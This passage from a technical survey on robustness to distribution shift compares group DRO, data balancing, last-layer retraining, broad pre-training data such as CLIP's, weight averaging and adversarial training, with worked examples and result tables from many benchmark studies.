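The grouped version had the lowest error under the worst class proportions on seven of the eight datasets, and was within 0.1 points of the lowest on the other. But its ordinary error was higher than ordinary training's on seven of the eight.

### Group DRO step by step

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the grouped version to deep networks and allowed any mixture of the groups, so the objective is the loss on the worst group. Each group combines a label with a spurious feature. For example, one of the four groups in the Waterbirds dataset is waterbirds on land.

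Training only on the group that is currently worst would make the network jump between groups, so the algorithm changes the group weights gradually. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the update for whole groups. With q_g for the weight of group g, L_g for its average loss and η for the step size, training works as follows:

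1. Give all groups the same weight.
2. Compute the average loss L_g of each group.
3. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(η · L_g).
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Update the network to reduce Σ q_g L_g.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5.

Suppose three groups have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4, and η is 1. The exponentials are 1.22, 1.65 and 4.06, which add up to 6.93. Starting from equal weights, the new weights are about 0.18, 0.24 and 0.59. If the losses stayed the same, a second step would give about 0.07, 0.13 and 0.80. In practice, the third group's loss should fall as training puts more weight on it, and its weight shrinks once another group has a higher loss. A smaller η changes the weights more slowly. With η = 0.1, the first step gives 0.32, 0.33 and 0.36.

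Sagawa and colleagues process small batches instead of whole groups, and report that the method takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They prove that it converges when the loss is convex, but the loss of a deep network is not convex. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a non-convex case, but only for a single neuron.

### Results, and why regularisation matters

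Sagawa and colleagues used three datasets, each with a spurious feature and at least one very small group:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land.
- In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 portraits show blond men.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" mostly appear in contradictions. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs have such a word in a second sentence that follows from the first.

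The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with ordinary training (ERM) next to group DRO.

| Dataset and setting | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
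| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, both methods fitted almost every training example, even in the smallest groups, which left group DRO with almost no loss to correct. The failure appears only on new images, probably because the network memorised the 56 waterbirds on land instead of learning what they have in common. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement in this situation, which describes CelebA and MultiNLI well, but group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds.

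Regularisation stops the network from memorising its training examples, either by penalising large weights or by stopping training early. With either, the network can't fit every example. The strong penalty in the table was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one. Ordinary training with that penalty fitted the rare groups poorly, and its accuracy on the worst group of the Waterbirds training images fell to 35.7%. Group DRO with the same penalty kept 97.5% accuracy on the worst group, and most of that carried over to new images.

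Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a hyperparameter. At C = 2, which worked best, this adds 0.27 to the smallest group's loss and 0.03 to the largest group's. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

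Zhai and colleagues explain why example weights stop mattering when a network fits all its training data. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained on squared error, each update adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. The example weights change only these multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of them fits every label exactly, so every weighting that reaches zero training loss ends at the same model.

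For instance, let the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have labels 1 and −1, and let training start from zero. The only combination of the inputs that fits both labels is the first minus the second, which gives the parameters (1, −1, 0). Training would still converge to these parameters if the second example had ten times the weight, though it would take a different path.

With the logistic loss, the parameters of a linear model grow without bound, but their direction converges to that of the widest-margin boundary, whatever weights the training examples are given. For very wide networks trained on squared error, Zhai and colleagues prove that the predictions of reweighted and ordinary training converge. Weak regularisation doesn't help, because if the training loss can still fall below ε, the predictions differ by at most an amount proportional to √ε. The regularisation has to be strong enough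 to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data, as it did in the experiments with group DRO.

The proof assumes that the weights converge to positive values, that the network is linear or extremely wide, and that training continues without early stopping. Real networks can learn new features in ways that extremely wide ones do not, so the result is a reason to be cautious about long training with weak regularisation, but it doesn't prove that group DRO can't work. Zhai and colleagues also suggest changing the loss, for example to give smaller groups wider margins.

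### Balancing, training twice and retraining the last layer

A simpler way to protect small groups is to remove examples from the larger ones until all groups are the same size. For Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares this subsampling with group DRO and with reweighting, which keeps all the data but draws examples from each group equally often.

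They also tested Just Train Twice, which needs no group labels for the training data. It trains an ordinary network briefly, collects the training examples the network gets wrong, and repeats those examples in the data for a second network. On Waterbirds, the first network should mostly fail on birds against unusual backgrounds, which are the examples the second network needs to see more often. However, if a bird is mislabelled, a correct prediction counts as a mistake, so the method would repeat that example too.

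Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method and ran each five times. Their fourth dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and its groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
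|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Reweighting classes | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

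Group DRO is clearly ahead only on MultiNLI. Negation words occur in just 7% of its pairs, so the network still has to learn other features. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing throws away too much data to remove such a mild correlation, whereas group DRO can adjust its weights to the losses. In earlier experiments on MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues obtained a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% with fixed weights, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

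For ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues reported at best 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, far below the 85.5% and 79.7% in the table, although both teams used the same type of network. The higher figures most likely come from a wider search for good settings, which means that the early results overstated the advantage of group DRO.

Subsampling was faster, taking about 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO, and it needed little regularisation. Restricting the search to weakly regularised models lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.5 points for subsampling, 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for group reweighting. This fits the explanation by Zhai and colleagues, because subsampling changes which examples the network has to fit, whereas reweighting only changes how much they count.

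All of the methods need some group labels. Idrissi and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Just Train Twice lost almost 20 points, which removes most of its appeal for a developer who has no group labels. A modest labelling budget should therefore go to the validation data first.

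Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, also takes little compute. The developer trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer on data with balanced groups. This works if the network has already learned the core features but gives them too little weight, as in the iWildCam experiment by Nasery and colleagues. Jo and colleagues cite later work that extends the method to cases with few or no group labels.

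### Choosing the uncertainty set

Group DRO allows every mixture of the groups, so developers don't have to make the difficult choice of how large the uncertainty set should be. If they use a ball around the source distribution instead, they have to choose its radius. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that a ball wide enough to contain the real shift may also contain shifts that could never happen, while a smaller ball may miss the real one. Training a model to handle impossible shifts reduces its accuracy with no benefit.

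Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, express this trade-off as a bound for transport balls. The bound applies to the extra loss in the target compared with the best possible model there:

extra loss ≤ L · (distance from the target to the ball) + C₂(r) + C_n

L limits how quickly the loss can change, C₂(r) is a penalty that grows with the radius r, and C_n does not depend on r. If the target lies at a distance of 0.3 from the source, a radius of 0.1 leaves 0.2 uncovered, and a radius of 0.3 covers the whole distance. Increasing the radius to 0.5 only raises the penalty. Ordinary training has a similar bound without the penalty, but that bound includes the full distance of 0.3.

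Developers therefore need some idea of how large the shift will be. Li and colleagues find that DRO compares well when developers know the size of a shift but not its direction. If developers know the direction but greatly underestimate the size, a related method called robust satisficing can have a better bound. It uses an acceptable loss instead of a radius, and limits how fast the loss may grow with distance from the source distribution. The study's tests involve stock and ordering decisions, so they offer little guidance on choosing a radius for images.

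Group DRO has a different weakness, because it assumes that each group will look the same in the target as it did in training. Jo and colleagues argue that this is least plausible for small groups. A sample of 56 pictures can't show every kind of waterbird on every kind of land. Their hierarchical set allows any mixture of the groups and also lets the examples within each group move:

U = all mixtures Σ β_g Q_g, where each Q_g comes from moving the examples of group g by at most ε/√n_g

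The weights β_g are nonnegative and sum to 1. The algorithm measures movement in the network's last hidden layer, as Volpi and colleagues do, and leaves labels unchanged. Because the limit depends on group size, the 56 waterbirds on land can move about eight times as far as the 3,498 landbirds on land. Jo and colleagues built new benchmarks by splitting the data so that the smallest group differs between the training and test sets. They report that existing robust methods consistently fail on these benchmarks, while theirs performs well.

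Without group labels, developers can also derive the set from the model's own predictions. Yang and colleagues do this for models that predict a number. Suppose a model predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, and its average squared error is 4 for short predicted stays and 9 for long ones. Its overall error would rise at a hospital with more long stays. The method simulates such shifts by reweighting the training data according to the prediction, and penalises the model if its error differs between the resulting "synthetic environments".

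This set is much narrower than a ball, but it covers only covariate shift, since the weights depend only on the inputs. The method also assumes that the noise in the outcome is independent of its true predictable part, a causal assumption that data from a single source can't fully test. In an experiment on gene activity, combining the method with one that uses several observed environments gave the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

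### When DRO is preferable to adversarial training

Group DRO is the better choice when developers can name the groups, expect their proportions to change, and care most about the group with the worst results. Adversarial training doesn't deal with changing proportions, because it weights every training example equally. Small pixel changes also can't turn a lake into a forest, whereas group DRO can give more weight to the few waterbirds in the data that already have a forest behind them. This preference is based on what each method varies, because neither Sagawa and colleagues nor Idrissi and colleagues included adversarial training in their comparisons.

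Developers should also check whether the worst group matters most. In the widest search by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.8% to 88.9% but lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 92.9%. The worst group, blond men, makes up less than 1% of the training images. If the proportions stay the same in use and every error matters equally, the ordinary network is better.

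Adversarial training is better suited than group DRO to small changes that could affect any input and that no group in the training data contains, such as deliberate attacks. Group DRO also offers no guarantee for data from a scanner that none of its groups used. Where group DRO is suitable, subsampling the groups is a sensible first attempt because it is fast and needs little tuning. Group DRO is worth the extra effort when subsampling would discard too much useful data, as it did on MultiNLI.

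## The case for ordinary training on broader data

Group DRO can't help with French storefronts if the training data contains none. Developers could instead collect more varied data and leave the training objective unchanged. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) argue for this approach in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, a study of CLIP, the OpenAI model that gained little from targeted augmentation. They conclude that CLIP's "robustness is dominated by the choice of the training distribution" and hope that researchers will put more effort into designing datasets.

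The case for ordinary training on broader data rests on two observations. Among models trained on the same data, standard accuracy tends to predict accuracy under distribution shift, even when the models are of very different kinds. Models trained on more varied data can be more accurate under shift than this relationship predicts.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks, and compared their accuracy on standard and shifted data. On many datasets, the results fall almost exactly on a straight line if both accuracies are on a probit scale:

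Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(standard accuracy) + b

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, so Φ⁻¹ turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. The scale stretches differences near 100%, where each extra point removes a larger share of the remaining errors. With a = 1 and b = −0.4, for example, a model with 80% standard accuracy would reach 67% on shifted data, one with 90% would reach 81%, and one with 95% would reach 89%.

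The table shows how well a line fits. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the dataset | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
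| iWildCam, networks pre-trained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues found that the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy stayed the same when they changed a network's size, regularisation or training time, and when they trained on as little as 1% of the images. Training on more images from the same source raised both accuracies but not effective robustness.

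Where accuracy under shift rises in line with standard accuracy, developers can pick the model with the highest standard accuracy. That method is unreliable on the Camelyon17 tumour images, where networks with a standard accuracy of 95% scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. This spread may help to explain why two benchmarks ranked DANN and ordinary training in opposite orders on these images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that models with higher standard accuracy can even do worse under shift when the training data is noisy and contains many irrelevant features.

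Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why the line appears. Two classes form round clouds of points with centres μ and −μ and spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). Suppose the shift multiplies μ by α, adds β times a random direction Δ to it, and multiplies the spread by γ. Then

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(standard accuracy) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖)

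In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero and all linear classifiers lie near the same line.

Models can fall off the line if Δ and θ are related. An attacker who knows θ can choose Δ to make the last term strongly negative. Conversely, broader training data may contain information about Δ, so training can find a θ that works under that shift. The linear fit also breaks down if the shift changes the shape of the clouds, as Gaussian noise does. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

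### What makes CLIP robust

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images from the web, using a contrastive loss that pulls each image's features towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, the developer writes a prompt such as "a photo of a duck" for every class, and CLIP picks the class whose prompt is closest to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, explains that captions are practical because the internet already contains vast amounts of text, whereas class labels require annotators.

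Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. If CLIP and a typical ImageNet model had the same ImageNet accuracy, this difference would give CLIP an effective robustness of about 6 points. According to Fang and colleagues, no earlier change to the training algorithm had improved robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The 204-model study by Taori and colleagues also found that more varied data was the main exception to this lack of improvement.

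CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet model in its data, its use of language and its loss, so Fang and colleagues varied these separately. To test language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one network on the images with this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same images with class labels. When accuracy under distribution shift was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, both networks fell on roughly the same line, far below CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

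They then switched to YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million other Flickr images. A CLIP model trained on these images and their captions reached 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on shifted test sets. For comparison, they trained a network on the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions contained exactly one class name. That network reached 35.7% and 18.8% without any language model. Both models had more effective robustness than networks trained on ImageNet.

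Contrastive training on ImageNet images produced little or no effective robustness, so the loss made little difference. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering the model's accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.

In these experiments, most of the gain came from the choice of images. The results are less conclusive about the role of language at CLIP's scale, since the best version of the recovered captions gave only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. They also don't establish which property of web images helps. Fang and colleagues credit the images' diversity but did not vary it on its own.

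### Were the test styles really unseen?

The web is full of drawings, so CLIP may simply have seen the styles of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches, in training. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, investigated this with LAION, the public collection of web images. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in a version of LAION with 400 million images, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They then removed similar images as follows:

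1. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, using the features of a CLIP model to measure similarity.
2. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that one.
3. Train a new CLIP model on the remaining images.

For ImageNet-Sketch, removing close matches excluded 8.3 million of about 201 million images and lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would reach only about 14%, so close matches account for about 5 points of a 36-point advantage.

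However, removing a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats in the data, and a model could learn from those what sketches look like. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the unlabelled images. With a strict threshold, they obtained 57 million images, about 98% of which should be natural. Their classifiers also showed that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's pruned dataset were renditions.

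The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of CLIP models trained on 57 million images each. Images of the wrong style had been removed from the test sets.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained only on natural images, without renditions, was less than half as accurate on renditions as a model trained on a random sample. The ratio of their accuracies was about 0.4 on most rendition test sets and changed little between 4 million and 57 million training images. On photographs, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the natural-image model matched the effective robustness of models trained on all of LAION.

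The 2024 experiment is the better test of whether CLIP can handle a new style, and it suggests that CLIP mostly can't. This is compatible with the conclusion of Fang and colleagues that data determines robustness, and it helps explain why. Broad data improves accuracy on renditions mainly because it includes images in that style. As with augmentations that resemble the test corruptions, this overlap is a flaw in the benchmark but useful to developers. The training data doesn't need many renditions either, because models trained on more photographs needed far fewer of them to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

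### Keeping robustness during fine-tuning

A hospital would usually fine-tune a model trained on broad data on its own labelled images, which can undo some of the benefit of the broader training. Fang and colleagues cite work by Andreassen and colleagues in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proposes a simple remedy called WiSE-FT. The developer keeps a copy of the original weights θ₀, fine-tunes the model to get new weights θ₁, and averages the two:

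θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

With the common choice α = 0.5, a weight that moved from 0.2 to 0.6 during fine-tuning becomes 0.4. The result is a single network, so running it takes no extra compute. Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces an inaccurate one, but θ₁ was fine-tuned from θ₀, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) summarises the effect as higher accuracy under shift with no loss of standard accuracy.

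Averaging two sets of weights requires both to have a final layer for the same classes. CLIP can build one from its prompts, but a network trained only on images can't. For such networks, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) first trains a new final layer on its own, then fine-tunes the whole network, and averages the weights from before and after that fine-tuning.

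Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, studied fine-tuning on unusual data. They took eight datasets related to ImageNet but with shifted distributions, such as ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-C. For each one, they fine-tuned a model on that dataset alone and measured the average change in accuracy on the other seven.

Before this fine-tuning, a vision transformer pre-trained on LAION-2B reached 55.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 28.0% for one trained on ImageNet alone. Afterwards, the models with the richest pre-training data were the least robust, which Hwang and colleagues link to small fine-tuning datasets. For the LAION-2B models, training only the last layer worked best, which suggests that their features were good and that full fine-tuning damaged them. The researchers used the same learning rate for all the pre-trained models in their main experiments,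 so a lower one might have done less harm.

The best method across the benchmark was to average the weights of four models: the original, one from ordinary fine-tuning, and two from different kinds of fine-tuning that penalise departures from the original.

Broad data also had a smaller advantage on synthetic shift. On ImageNet-C, the LAION-2B model reached 63.0% before fine-tuning on the shifted datasets. A model pre-trained on the much smaller ImageNet-21K with strong augmentation reached 66.5%, because the augmentation included several of the test corruptions.

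### Beyond web photographs

The evidence is less favourable for satellite images. *EarthShift* (2026) tests eight geospatial foundation models, large networks pre-trained on images of the Earth, on 11 tasks with five types of shift, including new places, periods and sensors. The models did 15 to 20% worse on shifted data on average, whatever their architecture, size, pre-training or fine-tuning. They were about as robust as general vision models, and even as fully supervised models. Doerksen and Kerner, who built the benchmark, also found that no model dominates. With full fine-tuning, each of the top three came first on at least one type of shift, but none on more than two.

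These results don't show which change caused the losses. *RSPDBench* (2026) notes that such benchmarks typically vary several factors at once, so data from a new place may also come from a different sensor.

Miller and colleagues had seen a related pattern with smaller models. Pre-training on ImageNet changed the line for wildlife photographs, but on FMoW it only moved models further along the existing one. They suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions but help little with satellite images, which are all taken from above. Pre-training may matter more when labels are scarce. Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) tested models on five environmental tasks with data from around the world and found that it tended to improve robustness when training data was limited.

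In radiology, *nnFoundation* (2026) compares 3D networks with and without pre-training on seven pairs of familiar and shifted datasets. The Dice score measures how much a predicted outline overlaps with the correct one, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Network | Dice, familiar data | Dice, shifted data | Average share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, pre-trained | 0.849 | 0.749 | 88.2% |
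| Convolutional, from scratch | 0.824 | 0.704 | 85.4% |
| Transformer, pre-trained | 0.822 | 0.727 | 88.5% |
| Transformer, from scratch | 0.655 | 0.512 | 78.2% |

Pre-training raised every score, but the convolutional network retained only about 3 points more under shift, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Most of the convolutional network's benefit therefore looks like better general accuracy. The transformer's gain is larger, but without pre-training it did poorly even on familiar data.

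### Broader data compared with adversarial training

Broader data is the better choice when developers can get existing examples that resemble the target, either directly or through a pre-trained model. A drawing differs from a photograph by far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow, but including a modest share of drawings in the training data can more than double accuracy on drawings. Developers should check what data a pre-trained model was trained on before relying on its size. If nobody has collected images from a new type of scanner, broader data may not cover it, and developers have to make assumptions about how the images will change.

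Broader data also does not replace adversarial training as a defence against deliberate attacks. Miller and colleagues note that ordinary models usually have little or no robustness to worst-case perturbations, even when their standard accuracy matches that of models trained to resist such perturbations. An attacker can search for changes that the trained model handles badly, and a larger set of unmodified images is unlikely to contain them.

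## Does robustness to small perturbations carry over to natural shift?

Adversarial training might help with natural shift, even though broader data does little against deliberate attacks. Natural shifts usually exceed the perturbation budget, so any benefit must come from the features the network learns during adversarial training. For example, features that depend on an object's shape rather than its fine texture may also remain useful when the camera changes.

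### Synthetic and natural robustness in 204 models

Taori and colleagues looked for this effect in their 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or special augmentation. Their 213 test conditions included seven natural shifts, 38 types of corruption, and PGD attacks. They compared each model's robustness on the synthetic tests with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which is how far its accuracy there exceeds what its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

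The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between models, and −0.05 for attacks, which accounts for practically none. Comparisons with the other natural shifts led to similar conclusions.

The correlations may be low partly because hardly any model had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which left little to predict. In what Taori and colleagues call the best case, a network trained on 300 million extra images reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Existing robustness methods, including adversarial training, brought little or no improvement on newly collected images, which is more direct evidence than the correlations.

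Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, correlated more closely with accuracy on new datasets than average robustness across all corruptions did. But models trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets, so the correlation does not provide a training method.

### Neighbouring video frames

Adversarial training looks better on a natural shift that consists of small changes. Taori and colleagues used two collections of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Neighbouring frames look alike to people, but networks often classify them differently. They measured standard accuracy on one chosen frame per video, and shifted accuracy on the frame the network classifies worst within ten frames of the chosen one.

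Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the first collection and 4.9 on the second. But on the worst frames, adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average less accurate than ordinary ones, by 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 on the second.

Both can be true because adversarial training also lowers accuracy on the chosen frames, which lowers the accuracy expected on the worst ones. The ordinary network is the better choice for a developer who wants correct answers on video.

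ImageNet-R is a stronger exception. One network combined adversarial training with a change to its architecture that removes noise from internal features. It had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, so it met both of Taori and colleagues' conditions for a useful method. AdvProp, which trains on both adversarial and clean images, reached 57.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R, the highest of any model without extra training data.

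### Changes of style, background and viewpoint

Later results suggest that renditions are a special case. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced ARES-Bench, a benchmark that covers 55 ImageNet models, including newer architectures such as the convolutional network ConvNeXt and several vision transformers. They trained their own adversarial versions with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and compared them with ordinary versions.

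The table shows their results for a ResNet-152 and for VGG19, an older, ordinary network with almost the same ImageNet accuracy as the adversarially trained ResNet-152. ImageNet-V contains images of 3D objects from viewpoints chosen to be difficult. The ImageNet-C score is 100% minus the error relative to AlexNet, an early network. The other figures are accuracies, and higher is better throughout.

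| Test | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-152, adversarial | VGG19, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.2 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 66.9 | 60.0 | 59.7 |
| ObjectNet | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| ImageNet-V | 14.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 30.7 | 24.4 | 11.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 40.5 | 47.2 | 27.6 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 10.3 | 16.7 | 2.8 |

On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-V, the adversarially trained network did about as well as an ordinary network of the same standard accuracy, so it lost accuracy without gaining effective robustness. On ImageNet-C it did much better than VGG19 but worse than the ordinary ResNet-152, the same pattern as on the video frames. It beat both only on renditions and stylised images.

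VGG19 is a convenient but imperfect comparison. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L and the ordinary ResNet-152 both reach about 78% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet the ConvNeXt-L scores 17.7% and the ResNet-152 scores 20.0%. By that comparison, adversarial training slightly reduces effective robustness to new backgrounds and viewpoints.

In ARES-Bench, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V for every network tested with and without it, and raised accuracy on ImageNet-R for all but one. The ImageNet-R result conflicts with *The Many Faces of Robustness*, where adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.7 points. In ARES-Bench it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 35.4% to 40.3%. The ResNet-50 in the earlier study also lost 17 points on ordinary photographs of the same classes, so its training may have been worse.

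Liu and colleagues describe the original vision transformer (ViT) as an exception to the general loss of natural robustness. Adversarial training of the medium-sized version, ViT-B, raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 32.8% to 50.7% and lowered it on ObjectNet by only half a point. They suggest that adversarial images act as data augmentation for an architecture with few built-in assumptions about images. The ordinary ViT-B was also a weak baseline. With pre-training on ImageNet-21K and no adversarial training, the same network reached 56.8% on ImageNet-R and 27.4% on ObjectNet, compared with the adversarially trained version's 12.7% on ObjectNet.

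### The Fourier account

The spatial frequencies that a network relies on may partly explain why adversarial training helps with renditions but not with new viewpoints. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies vary slowly across the picture and carry broad shapes and lighting, while high frequencies vary from pixel to pixel and carry fine texture.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used this to explain a puzzling result on corrupted images. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both improved accuracy under noise and many kinds of blur, but reduced it under fog and lower contrast. To see how the corruptions differ, they subtracted the original image x from its corrupted version C(x) and measured how much of the difference has a high frequency:

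high-frequency share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

The filter H keeps only high frequencies. A relatively large share of noise is at high frequencies, and blur also mainly affects them because it removes fine detail. Fog and contrast changes are concentrated in low frequencies.

They then added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, at a fixed strength, and recorded each network's errors. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and Gaussian noise made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. When the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

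The table shows percentage accuracies on some of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. AutoAugment augments images with a learned mixture of operations. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because CIFAR-10-C includes corruptions of both kinds.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
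| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 88 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Average over all 15 | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |

Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on the metric. Its average accuracy was 4 points higher than ordinary training's, but its mean corruption error, which divides each error rate by the ordinary network's before averaging, was 8% worse. The difference comes from corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. Under fog, for example, adversarial training raised the error rate from 10% to 27%, a ratio of 2.7.

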